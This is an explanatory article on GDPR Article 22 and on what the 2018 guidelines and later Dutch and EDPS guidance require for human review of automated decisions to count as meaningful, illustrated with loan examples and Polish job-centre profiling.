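# What GDPR guidance requires of a human reviewer: authority, competence and information

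## The GDPR rule on automated decisions and who interprets it

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's general law on personal data. It has applied to companies and public bodies since May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes about people without a human taking part. *Automated decision making, profiling and Online tracking*, a guidance page from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), gives the example of a system automatically rejecting someone for a loan or a job.

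Article 22 does not cover decisions in which a human takes a meaningful part, so its scope depends on what "meaningful" means. The most detailed official answer is in the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which the Article 29 Working Party, a group of national regulators, revised in February 2018 ("the 2018 guidelines"). Under the guidelines, the reviewer, who checks or takes a decision with a system's output in front of them, needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

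### What Article 22 restricts

Suppose someone applies for a loan on a bank's website. Software calculates a credit score from the applicant's income, debts and payment history, and a few seconds later the screen shows a refusal. Under the GDPR, the bank is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data and is responsible for the decision. The applicant is the data subject. Calculating the score is profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person.

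Article 22(1) gives a person the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing ..." if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions often involve profiling, but they don't have to. The Working Party gave the example of speeding fines based purely on camera evidence, which are automated but involve no profiling because the process doesn't evaluate the driver. It would become profiling if the size of the fine depended on the driver's habits over time.

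The Working Party treated Article 22(1) as a general prohibition that applies whether or not the person objects, even though the article is worded as a "right". It relied partly on recital 71, a paragraph of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, which says such decisions "should be allowed" in certain listed cases. If lawmakers had to list the cases in which they allow these decisions, they presumably did not allow them in general. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, took the same view in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment on credit scores. A bank whose software refuses loans without a valid exception is therefore in breach from the first refusal, even if no applicant complains.

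The prohibition covers only decisions with serious effects, which can be either legal or "similarly significant". A legal effect is a change in someone's legal status or rights, including their rights under a contract. The Working Party's examples are the cancellation of a contract, the denial of a housing benefit provided for by law, and a refusal of entry to a country. A loan refusal fits better in the second category, because applicants generally have no legal right to a loan. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a typical case, alongside recruitment without any human intervention.

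Beyond those two examples, the Working Party admitted that it was hard to be precise about where the boundary lies. It pointed to decisions that could significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, that have a prolonged or permanent impact, or that at the extreme lead to exclusion or discrimination. Decisions about access to credit, health care, employment and education could all qualify. The Working Party also noted that the GDPR added the word "similarly", which was missing from the equivalent article of the 1995 directive that preceded it, and concluded that the effect must be comparable in weight to a legal one. Most targeted advertising does not meet that standard, but the same advertisement can affect some people more than others. Someone in financial difficulty who regularly sees offers of high-interest loans may take them up and go further into debt.

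### The exceptions and the right to a human

A controller may take a solely automated decision with serious effects only if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, must meet further conditions.

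The bank in the example would most likely rely on the contract exception, since the applicant is trying to enter into a loan agreement. The automated decision must be "necessary" for the contract, which on the Working Party's reading means the controller must show that no other effective and less intrusive method would achieve the same goal. The guidelines give the example of a business that might pass this test because it receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and cannot practically find suitable candidates without first using software to discard irrelevant applications. A bank with a modest number of applications and a team of loan officers would find it harder to show necessity.

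The exception for decisions that a law authorises matters more to public bodies. Recital 71 mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a possible use. The authorising law must itself set out suitable measures to protect the people concerned, but Article 22 does not list them.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, Article 22(3) requires the controller to let the person at least obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The loan applicant could ask the bank to have an employee look at the refusal, and could explain, for example, that an old debt on the file belongs to someone else.

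A human can therefore be involved before the decision takes effect, as when a loan officer considers the score and decides whether to lend, or afterwards, as when an employee reconsiders a refusal the software has already issued. The Working Party wrote its reviewer criteria for the earlier point, where the consequences for the controller are much larger.

### Why the presence of a human matters so much

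The Working Party illustrated the difference with two versions of an online loan application. In one, a human decides whether to grant the loan based on a machine-produced profile. In the other, an algorithm decides and the system delivers the answer without any prior and meaningful assessment by a human. Even if the data and score are identical, Article 22 applies only to the second version, because only that decision is solely automated.

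If the loan officer takes a real part in the decision, Article 22 does not apply and the bank does not need any of its three exceptions. The bank does not have to show that automation was necessary for the contract or collect explicit consent, and the applicant loses the right under Article 22(3) to have a human step in and to contest the outcome. The GDPR also clearly guarantees "meaningful information about the logic involved" only for decisions within Article 22.

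The rest of the GDPR applies to profiling whether or not a human makes the final decision. The bank needs a lawful basis for using the data, and the data must be accurate. The applicant can ask for the input data and the resulting profile, have errors in either corrected, and in some cases object to the profiling. But these are rights over data, and an applicant can use all of them and still have no right under the GDPR to make the bank reconsider the loan.

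Controllers therefore have a strong incentive to put a human into the process, but a weaker incentive to have that person review decisions carefully, which takes time and trained staff. The Working Party accepted that routine human involvement can be impractical at high volumes, and high volume is usually why an organisation bought the software. The cheapest arrangement is to have an employee confirm whatever appears on the screen. If that were enough, almost any controller could avoid Article 22 by paying a few salaries. The guidelines explicitly rule this out. They say a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and that a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result.

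Article 22 contains none of this. It uses the word "solely" without defining it. Read literally, "solely" could mean that any human involvement, even a click, takes a decision outside the article. The requirement that involvement be meaningful is an interpretation, and its weight depends on who made it.

### Who interprets the rule

The Article 29 Working Party, named after the article of the 1995 directive that created it, was an independent advisory body made up mainly of representatives of the national data protection authorities. It adopted the final version of the guidelines about three months before the GDPR began to apply, so it had no cases under the new article to draw on. On 25 May 2018 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced the Working Party and endorsed the guidelines. The Board brings together the national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS),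 who oversees the EU's own institutions.

Enforcement is mostly a national matter. Each member state has at least one data protection authority, which can investigate a controller, order it to change or stop what it is doing, and fine it. The maximum fine for a breach of Article 22 is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The controller can challenge the authority's decision in a national court, and individuals can also sue a controller directly. When a national court is unsure what the GDPR means, it can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose answer binds courts and authorities in every member state.

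Guidelines have no such force. The GDPR gives the EDPB the task of issuing them to encourage consistent application, but not the power to make law through them, so a court can read Article 22 differently. The Board can issue binding decisions only in a narrower setting, chiefly when national authorities disagree over a cross-border case. The 2018 guidelines are still persuasive because they set out the considered view of the regulators who enforce the GDPR, and those regulators tend to apply what they have jointly agreed. A bank designing its loan process can best treat the reviewer criteria as a good prediction of how the authority will judge it, with some risk that a court will later be stricter or more lenient.

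### The Digital Omnibus

Article 22 may change. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and several other digital laws. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the national governments sit, decide on the proposal as equals, according to the Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The current Article 22 remains in force until both agree on a text.

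The Commission proposed two changes to the article. Instead of giving people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions, the article would state that such decisions are allowed when certain conditions are met. Under the contract exception, the fact that a human could also take the decision would no longer count against the controller. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, criticised both changes. Its *Beyond Simplification* argues that the proposal would weaken the article as a structural safeguard and that automation could become the default in employment, credit and access to services.

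The change to the contract exception is the more serious of the two. A ban with three exceptions allows the same decisions as a permission limited to the same three cases. The new structure would therefore matter mainly in doubtful cases, because courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly and might be less strict with a permission. The change to the contract exception would alter results directly. The bank with a capable team of loan officers, which struggles to show necessity under the 2018 guidelines, could automate its refusals despite having that team.

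In their joint opinion of 11 February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS objected less strongly to the package's changes on automated decisions than to its proposed new definition of personal data. According to the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, a news release on the opinion, they urged lawmakers to reject the new definition. They said the changes on automated decisions needed fine-tuning, and asked for clarification to make them "meaningful and legally sound".

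Governments in the Council soon backed away from the new structure. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text that appeared to have dropped the restructuring of Article 22. Recital 38 of a later draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) of 22 June, again describes a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with exceptions. It also appears to keep the Commission's looser contract test, adding that a controller with several equally effective automated solutions should use the less intrusive one.

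The draft came off the Council's agenda at the end of June after Germany and seven other member states asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026) by AAVIT, an industry association. The governments reached agreement on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's summary of their position, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting but does not mention Article 22, so the June draft remains the better guide to the Council's thinking on automated decisions.

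The Parliament is further behind. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) says the report largely preserves the safeguards on automated decision-making from an earlier draft by the civil liberties committee. Members then tabled many amendments. *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb, analyses more than 1,000 on the GDPR and ePrivacy alone. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that the Parliament's negotiations paused over divisions within its largest group, the centre-right EPP. White noted on 22 October that talks between the institutions can begin only once the Parliament has settled its position. In March, the heads of government had asked for agreement on all such packages before the end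 of 2026, which now looks unlikely for this one.

The reform does not directly target the criteria for human reviewers. Recital 38, in both the Commission's wording and the Council's June version, deals with when a controller may leave a decision to a machine, not with what a human must do for a decision to stop being solely automated. The Parliament's text could still differ, since MLex mentions its safeguards without describing them.

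The indirect effects could still be considerable. If the looser contract test becomes law, the bank will have less reason to involve a loan officer before the decision, because it will no longer need one to comply. Human review would then happen mostly afterwards, at the request of applicants who know they can ask for it. EDRi warned that human intervention might in that case become a formality.

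By contrast, recital 40a of the Council's June draft calls on national authorities to keep their guidance consistent with guidelines that the EDPB has adopted, and to update or repeal it where necessary. That would strengthen the Board's guidelines among regulators, though not in court. It is less clear whether the recital would cover the 2018 guidelines, which the Board endorsed but did not write.

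## What the guidelines say about the reviewer

The Article 29 Working Party used only three sentences of the 2018 guidelines to explain what makes human involvement count. They are in chapter IV.A, which deals with whether a decision is solely automated. The controller has to make sure that human oversight is meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The reviewer should have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. Chapter IV.F contains a similar passage for cases where the software has already decided and the person affected asks for a human to look again.

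The Working Party did not define authority, competence or relevant data in either passage. The best clues to what it meant are how the two passages differ, what it changed between the draft and the final text, and how regulators have since interpreted the guidelines.

### Review before and after the decision

| | Before the decision (chapter IV.A) | After the decision (chapter IV.F) |
|---|---|---|
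| Purpose | To establish whether Article 22 applies | To protect someone who has received a solely automated decision |
| The reviewer | Has the "authority and competence" to change the decision | Has the "appropriate authority and capability" to change it |
| The data | Considers all the relevant data | Makes a "thorough assessment" of all the relevant data, including anything the data subject adds |
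| If the review falls short | The decision is solely automated and needs an exception | The controller has not provided the human intervention it owes |

"Competence" and "capability" probably mean the same thing here. "Competence" most naturally means knowledge and skill, because "authority" already covers the formal power that lawyers often call competence, as in the competence of a court. "Capability" could be slightly wider and include practical means, such as a working button that reverses a refusal. But a reviewer without one would also struggle to satisfy chapter IV.A, because they could not influence the result.

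The guidelines mention what the data subject adds because, by that stage, the applicant has seen the refusal and has a right under Article 22(3) to express a point of view. That right would be worthless if the reviewer could ignore what the applicant said. Before the decision, the applicant often has nothing to respond to, but the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, applies the same idea to that stage too. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft of its guidance, says that the relevant data can include additional information from the data subject.

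The remaining difference is that only the later review has to be "thorough". A loan officer who glances through a complete file before approving a refusal has arguably considered all the data, but has hardly assessed it thoroughly. On a strict reading, the later review therefore has to be more careful than the earlier one. It would be odd if the Working Party had intended this, since the earlier review has the larger legal consequence.

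Article 22 still applies to an automated decision that a person reviews only afterwards, however carefully. Suppose a bank's software refuses 1,000 applicants in a month and 30 of them ask for a human review. Even if staff handle those 30 requests perfectly, nobody has reviewed the other 970 refusals, and the bank needs an exception under Article 22 for all 1,000.

The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, made the same point to the country's tax administration, which uses software called selection tools to pick out tax returns for further checks. In the annexes to a letter, *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025), the authority rejected the idea that profiling with these tools is permissible as long as a human steps in after the decision. It said this reading fits neither the text nor the principles of Article 22.

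The Dutch authority nevertheless uses one term, "meaningful human intervention", and one test for both stages. Intervention is meaningful if a human's assessment, rather than the computer's, determines the consequences. The tax administration prefers the term meaningful human "contribution" when the human is involved before the decision. Its preference has some merit, because a single term makes it easier to think that either kind of review is enough.

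### Actual influence on the result

In the Working Party's example of fabricated human involvement, the person has no "actual influence on the result". Actual influence could require that the reviewer at least sometimes depart from the system's output, or only that there be a real possibility of a different outcome.

Another example in the same chapter supports the second reading. An automated process produces what is in effect a recommendation, and a human "reviews and takes account of other factors in making the final decision". The Working Party said that this decision is not solely automated, and it did not require the human to reject the recommendation. A loan officer who reads forty files closely and agrees with the software every time has therefore taken part in all forty decisions. However, her record looks the same as that of a colleague who clicked "confirm" on every file without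 reading any of them.

An outsider needs other evidence to tell the two apart, and the Working Party asked controllers to create some. The controller should record the degree of any human involvement, and the stage at which it takes place, in the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the written risk analysis that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing. For the bank, the entry might say that a loan officer reads the full application after the software calculates the score and before the letter goes out, and can approve or refuse it.

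Having human reviewers does not exempt a controller from carrying out an impact assessment. Article 35(3)(a) of the GDPR requires one when an organisation systematically and extensively evaluates people by automated means and bases decisions with serious effects on the evaluation. Unlike Article 22, it does not contain the word "solely", so the Working Party concluded that it also covers decisions in which a human takes part. A bank that considers itself outside Article 22 because its loan officers decide will therefore usually have to describe in the assessment what those officers do. A regulator can compare that description with the officers' daily practice, though the description alone doesn't prove that the review is meaningful.

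The assessment can also lead controllers to redesign a process. The Working Party recommended it to those who are unsure whether Article 22 covers their plans. If it does and no exception applies, they should not go ahead with the fully automated version, but they can redesign the process by "significantly increasing the level of human intervention". Adding a reviewer is therefore a legitimate way to avoid Article 22, provided that the reviewer has a real role in the decision.

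### From the draft to the final text

The Article 29 Working Party adopted a first version of the guidelines on 3 October 2017 and revised it four months later. Both versions contain the same ban on fabricated involvement and the phrase "authority and competence". The most important change to the reviewer passage is in the data the reviewer has to consider, which went from "all the available input and output data" in the draft to "all the relevant data" in the final text.

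The new wording is less demanding than the draft in that the reviewer can ignore data that don't matter. A credit model may use hundreds of variables, and the draft would have required a loan officer to look at every available one. But the new wording is also more demanding, because the draft covered only the system's inputs and outputs. A letter from the applicant's employer that nobody entered into the software is not input data, but it may well be relevant, so the loan officer may now have to consider it. The draft also referred only to "available" data, which might have allowed a bank to reduce the reviewer's work by making less data available.

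The Working Party also tightened its loan example. In the draft, a loan decision was fully automated if the applicant received it "without any meaningful human input". The Working Party changed this to "without any prior and meaningful assessment by a human" in the final text. Under the new wording, a person must assess the application before the applicant receives the decision, so merely typing the application into the system would not be enough.

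The final guidelines make two smaller changes to the draft. The reviewer passage now includes an instruction to record human involvement in the impact assessment. Where the draft said "to qualify as human intervention", the final text says "human involvement", apparently to reserve "intervention" for the right to a review after the decision. If so, the change is incomplete, because an example about mortgages still refers to "meaningful intervention" by humans before a decision.

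The passage on later review moved to a later section of the same chapter, but its wording, including "capability" and "all the relevant data", did not change from the October 2017 version. The revision therefore brought the earlier stage into line with the later one on data but kept the mismatch between "competence" and "capability". This suggests that the Working Party was not trying to set two different standards.

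### Guidance since 2018

The Working Party said in 2018 that it might add details to the guidelines. Seven years later, the Dutch authority still quoted the 2018 wording as the standard and wrote that what makes human intervention meaningful "has not yet been fully defined".

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is a self-assessment tool for the EU's own institutions. Many of its items turn the general criteria into things an auditor can check, such as whether a reviewer's task description explicitly mentions that the reviewer can override the system. The EDPS also warned against using reviewers to compensate for a bad system. If software needs frequent human intervention to work properly, the institution should fix it before putting it into use. The checklist is not a formal test of compliance, and the EDPS does not supervise banks or national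 tax offices.

The Dutch guidance deals more directly with what makes a decision solely automated. The authority put its draft out for consultation in March 2025 and published the final version in late July. It wrote the draft for the people who design human review and for those who carry it out, whom it calls "assessors". It drew on the 2018 guidelines, academic research, some court decisions and its staff's experience, and discussed the text with other European authorities. The guidance mainly covers review before a decision. The authority considered the same points relevant to review afterwards, but did not write the document for that purpose.

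The guidance has four parts, each with questions for an organisation to ask about its own process:

- **Human** covers what a person can add to the system's output, including the factors the reviewer considers and the knowledge the reviewer needs.
- **Technology and design** deals with the ways a system can steer the reviewer, for instance through the layout of the screen or the order of the data.
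- **Process** is about timing, workload, the reviewer's authority and the support available.
- **Governance** concerns the organisation's own responsibility for documentation, training and monitoring.

The three criteria from 2018 cover only part of this structure. Information and competence belong to the first part and authority to the third. Most of the rest concerns the reviewer's working conditions. For example, a bank could appoint a skilled loan officer, let her overrule the software and give her the complete file, but allow her only twenty seconds per applicant. She would formally meet the 2018 criteria but would not have time to use the file or her authority.

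In the draft, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens described the guidance as "not a checklist", because not every question suits every process and the circumstances of each case are decisive. That left the guidance's legal status unclear, and several respondents to the consultation asked about it, according to the authority's summary of the responses, *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). In its press release on the final version, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the authority presented the guidance as practical help and education. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), a short entry in a database of digital regulation, goes too far in saying that the guidance "requires" and "mandates" various measures.

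The guidance is not binding, but organisations would be unwise to ignore it, because it shows what the Dutch regulator will look for. About two weeks after publication, the regulator cited it in its letter to the tax administration, warning that a decision may still count as solely automated if time pressure or an unclear system hampers the employee.

Companies, trade associations, public bodies, foundations and academics responded to the consultation. The authority's summary does not link comments to respondents, so readers cannot tell which requests came from industry. Several respondents wanted clear definitions of a "decision" and of a "significant" effect. Some argued that meaningful review is impossible if nobody can explain the algorithm in terms a human understands, and some thought that a system should never give a reviewer a finished decision. Some were also concerned that organisations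 would blame individual reviewers for errors caused by broader choices, such as using the software at all.

The final version kept the four parts and did not add the requested definitions. The authority said it would work separately on the question of when a decision significantly affects someone. The final version also appears to add AI literacy, broadly the ability to understand and use AI systems sensibly. The March draft does not use the term, but Digital Policy Alert lists it among the things the final guidance expects of reviewers. Several respondents had asked for attention to it.

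### One refusal, three reviewers

In the earlier loan example, the applicant's file contains an old debt that belongs to someone else. The software gives the applicant a score of 480, and the bank lends only to people who score at least 520. The debt lowers the score by 90 points, so the correct score would be 570 and the bank would grant the loan. An employee has to confirm each refusal before the letter goes out. In each of the following versions, the employee lacks exactly one of the things the guidelines require.

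Marta lacks authority. She has assessed loans for fifteen years, understands the scoring system and has the whole file on her screen. She notices that the debt is recorded under a different date of birth, but the bank allows her only to confirm the refusal or leave a comment. Nobody reads the comments until the end of the month, so the refusal goes out.

Joris lacks competence. He can approve any loan with one click and sees the same file as Marta, but the bank moved him from its call centre last week and has not trained him in lending or in how the score works. He doesn't realise that a single debt can cut the score by 90 points, or that a mismatched date of birth suggests a mix-up, so when he sees a score below the limit, he confirms the refusal.

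Ines lacks information. She is as experienced as Marta and as free to approve loans as Joris, but her screen shows only the applicant's income, the score and a recommendation to refuse. The payment history is in another system, which she cannot open. Nothing she can see looks wrong, so she confirms the refusal too.

Marta's case is the easiest. She worked out the right answer but had no actual influence on the decision, so the refusal is solely automated. The bank could fix this by sending her comments to a colleague who can reverse the refusal, as long as that colleague acts before the letter goes out.

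The bank has a better defence in Joris's case than in Marta's, because he could have approved the loan. But the Working Party asked for both authority and competence. Joris has no basis for using his authority, so it protects the applicant no better than Marta's comment box, and the refusal is probably solely automated as well. Joris's problem would be harder for a regulator to discover, because it would have to check training records or talk to him, whereas it could see what Marta cannot do from the bank's software settings.

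Ines's case is the most difficult. She exercises real judgement about what she sees, and on other days she may overrule the software because an applicant's income is high enough. The Working Party wrote that a reviewer "should" consider all the relevant data, but did not say what follows if some are missing. The Dutch authority was also cautious, writing in its letter that an assessment may not be meaningful enough if the employee cannot access all the relevant data. The argument against the bank is strong here because the missing record would have reversed the outcome and the bank had designed the screen without it. If the screen had left out only a previous address, the refusal might well have counted as a human decision.

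Suppose the bank accepts that the refusal was solely automated, and the applicant asks for a review and explains that the debt belongs to someone else. Ines now has the fact she was missing and can grant the loan. Joris might grant it if he understands why the debt matters. Marta already knew about the mistake, but she still lacks the authority to grant the loan.

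## Authority: the power to change the outcome

The Article 29 Working Party asked that reviewers have authority "to change the decision", so a reviewer has authority if she can change the outcome the software produced. A bank reviewer who can only confirm a refusal or leave a comment lacks that authority, even if she knows the refusal is wrong.

In practice this takes formal permission to override the software, a technical means of doing so, and enough freedom from pressure to use it. Suppose Marta's bank tries to fix its process. It first rewrites her job description to let her approve loans the software has refused. She now has permission, but her screen hasn't changed and the refusals still go out. The bank then adds an "approve" button, which gives her the means, but it also expects her to finish 120 files in an eight-hour day, or one every four minutes. For each override she must send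 head office a written explanation. Writing it takes her fifteen minutes, the time allowed for almost four files, and perhaps leads to an awkward phone call. She faces no extra work or trouble if she confirms a wrong refusal, so after a few weeks she will probably start to let doubtful refusals through.

The 2018 guidelines clearly cover permission. They also cover the technical means, at least by implication, because a reviewer who cannot carry out her decision has no actual influence on the result. The reviewer passages do not mention workload or penalties, so the bank could argue that Marta now has all the authority the guidelines ask for. But the Working Party also made the controller responsible for ensuring that oversight is more than a token gesture, and an employer that attaches enough extra work or penalties to overrides can get the same results as one that forbids them.

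### The Dutch guidance on authority, workload and culture

In its 2025 draft, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wrote that a reviewer must be allowed to overrule the algorithm and should do so when necessary. It warned that someone with formal permission may still face obstacles. According to Digital Policy Alert, the final version also calls for "genuine authority" and manageable workloads.

The draft gives the example of an organisation that uses an algorithm to monitor its employees' performance. A manager receives an automatic email saying that an employee is underperforming. The manager immediately sees that the alert is linked to the wrong employee, but has never received instructions on how to change anything in the system.

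Nobody has forbidden this manager to correct the alert, and the system may well have a function for it, but the manager doesn't know how to do it. The Dutch authority put the example under authority, which makes sense even though a lack of practical knowledge might seem to be a matter of competence. The manager's judgement about the employee is sound, but because the manager can't find the correction function, the employee is no better off than if it didn't exist.

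Organisational culture can have a similar effect. The authority warned that reviewers may not feel free to go against an algorithm in an organisation that is strongly hierarchical or punishes mistakes harshly. It wanted reviewers to be able to override without being punished for a mistake, but added that incorrect decisions can still have consequences for them and that the controller should be able to check the quality of their work. These aims conflict if the controller checks only overrides, because agreeing with the software is then always safer for the reviewer. The conflict is smaller if the controller checks a sample of all decisions and treats a wrongly confirmed refusal as seriously as a wrong override. The authority noted that monitoring can still make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm openly, so it matters how the organisation explains the monitoring.

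The authority set no minimum time per decision because the right amount depends on the context. It said that human intervention generally becomes less meaningful as the reviewer has less time. It suggested that organisations ask how long reviewers usually take, how many decisions they assess each day and whether they have a daily minimum. It also quoted a 2019 paper by Ben Wagner on moderators who review content flagged by an algorithm on a large social network. They typically have a few seconds per item, and Wagner concluded that it would be hard to call them decision makers.

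Time pressure affects a reviewer's authority as well as her care, because agreeing with the software is usually quicker than overriding it. To override it, she has to find the problem, work out the right answer and often explain it. A tight daily target therefore pushes her towards the software's answer, even if the target doesn't favour either outcome.

### Profiling in Polish job centres

The Dutch authority took its main real-world example from Poland. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three "profiles", according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, two sociologists at the University of Warsaw, studied the system over several years. Their *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018) describes how it worked and gives figures on how staff used it.

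The system used a 24-question questionnaire. The software filled in eight answers from data the job centre already had, such as age, education and length of unemployment. A counsellor interviewed the person and answered the rest by choosing from fixed lists. Each answer had a score, and the software used the scores to calculate the person's "distance from labour market" and "job readiness", which determined the profile.

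About a third of unemployed people were placed in the third profile, for those with the lowest "employment potential". They had no access to the job centres' regular programmes, and job centres rarely ran the special programmes meant for them, so most received no offer of support. People could not appeal against their profile or see which answers the counsellor had ticked. Anyone with a wrong profile had to rely mainly on the counsellor to change it.

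Counsellors had permission to change the profile, and the software included the option. Yet they did so in only 0.58% of all cases, according to labour ministry figures from 2015 reported in the 2018 paper, although 49.3% of counsellors had done it at least once. One understaffed office processed 60 to 70 people a day when the system was new. At the national rate, it would have changed about two profiles a week.

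The low override rate is poor evidence that counsellors agreed with the algorithm's results. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) studied why counsellors overrode it so rarely, using interviews, statistics and documents, including the ministry's staff handbooks, letters to job centre directors and evaluations of the system. They found that counsellors were reluctant to override the algorithm even though they were critical of it.

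The way the system recorded corrections partly explained this. To change a profile, a counsellor had to type a justification, which took time and which the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded all changes. Training seems to have discouraged corrections too. The Dutch authority quotes a passage of the 2022 study in which a counsellor recalled that a trainer, who had helped design the tool, said not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it" and staff would have to explain themselves.

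A controller that keeps no record of overrides will find it hard to prove that its reviewers have any influence. The problem in Poland was that counsellors had to explain their decision only when they disagreed with the tool, so accepting a wrong profile required no justification. Policymakers had also promoted the tool as "objective", in contrast to the "subjective" assessments of frontline staff, so a counsellor who changed a profile appeared to be replacing a better judgement with a worse one. The training materials presented the override largely as a defence against cheating, telling counsellors that they could change a profile if they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and answers.

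Counsellors were also very short of time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. The average interview in December of that year lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes at most. Writing even a short justification would have made an interview noticeably longer.

It is difficult to say how much each of these factors mattered. The Dutch draft attributes the rarity of overrides to fear of punishment, but the 2022 study gives a broader explanation, including ambiguous policy, local management, working conditions and differences between individual counsellors. The trainer's warning comes from one person's recollection. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), a follow-up based on the same Polish system, argues that earlier research concentrated on people's cognitive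 tendency to rely too much on automated systems and neglected the setting in which they work. If that is right, training reviewers to be more sceptical will not help much where the employer still discourages them from acting on their doubts.

Counsellors also had more influence than the 0.58% figure suggests, because they could affect the profile through the answers they entered. For example, a question about obstacles to finding work offered 22 answers, but homelessness was not one of them. One counsellor said she ticked "too much competition" if she thought the real problem was the lack of an address. The 2022 study found that counsellors used some of this discretion to work around the algorithm without openly correcting it.

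This kind of influence may not count as authority. It changes results, and choosing between answers involves more judgement than copying data into a form, but a counsellor who picks the closest answer on a list has not necessarily considered whether the resulting profile suits the person. Staff also use the workaround despite the official process, so one counsellor may use it and the next may not, and the controller may not know about it. The Working Party requires the controller to ensure meaningful oversight, so a job centre could hardly defend itself by pointing to influence that its own rules discouraged.

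The Polish case supports a wider criticism of relying on human reviewers. Green (2022) argues that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms let agencies and vendors escape accountability for the harm the algorithms cause. Green would require agencies to provide empirical evidence that their proposed oversight works, and to obtain democratic approval, before they adopt an algorithm. The 2018 guidelines are much less demanding. But a trial in a few job centres, with interviews as well as override counts, might have shown the Polish ministry that its safeguard was weak.

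### A reviewer who can only escalate

Many organisations give reviewers only some of the power to change an outcome. Suppose Marta still can't approve a loan herself, but can send a refusal to a senior colleague, and the bank holds the letter until he decides. In one month she reads 1,000 refusals and escalates 50. The colleague has full authority over those 50, so they are human decisions as long as he assesses them properly. The other 950 are harder to classify, because the only person who read them could not have approved them.

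The bank can argue that Marta influenced all 1,000 decisions, since any file she escalated would have received a fresh decision. The Dutch draft gives this argument some support, because it accepts that several people can share a review, which it calls "team-in-the-loop". ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a guidance page from the UK's data protection regulator on the British version of the rule, also focuses on the outcome, describing solely automated decisions as those that do not reflect "real human control over the end result".

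An applicant among the 950 could answer that the Working Party wanted review by someone with the authority to change the decision, and Marta isn't that person. This is the more literal reading of the guidance. The bank's position is still reasonable if escalation is easy and reliably stops the letter, because Marta and her colleague together then have the same power as a single reviewer. It is much weaker if the colleague has time for only ten files a month, because Marta would soon learn not to send him an eleventh, and most refusals would again go out whatever she thinks of them.

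### A reviewer who can reverse refusals but not approvals

A bank might let its reviewers turn refusals into approvals but not approvals into refusals, because it believes only refusals hurt applicants. When the software refuses an applicant, the reviewer then has full authority over the case. If the reviewer also meets the other criteria, the refusal is not solely automated.

No human can change the approvals, so they are solely automated. The wording of Article 22 suggests that the bank needs an exception for them, because an approval that commits the bank to lend has legal effects, and the article does not say that a decision's effects must be bad. The bank could argue that people who get the loan they asked for need no protection from the decision, and few satisfied borrowers are likely to complain. But an approval can be unwelcome, for example if the software approves half the requested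 amount or sets a very high interest rate.

The reverse arrangement is much worse for applicants, because a reviewer who can only turn approvals into refusals may be useful to the bank but cannot help a person the software has wrongly refused. Employers can produce a similar effect without any technical restriction. In a Dutch example, an intermediary that assesses insurance claims instructs its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. The reviewers can still formally accept any claim, but under that instruction it becomes harder to do so with each claim they accept.

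A reviewer's authority also depends on the range of outcomes she can choose from. The Dutch data protection authority pointed out that an algorithm may leave a reviewer with only a yes or no where she could previously have found a tailored solution. For example, a loan officer who used to offer borderline applicants a smaller loan, but now has to approve or refuse the full amount, has lost some of her authority even though she can reverse every refusal.

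### A reviewer who needs a manager's signature

Suppose a bank's reviewer can override the software only if her manager signs. The bank could argue that humans still have authority over the decision, because she and her manager can together change any outcome. Banks often require a second signature for large loans anyway, and humans still make those decisions.

The objection to requiring a manager's signature is that it makes the software's answer the default. An employee can confirm a refusal alone with a click but must talk to a manager to reverse it. Polish counsellors rarely changed a profile, even though they needed only a written justification, which is less demanding than getting a manager's approval.

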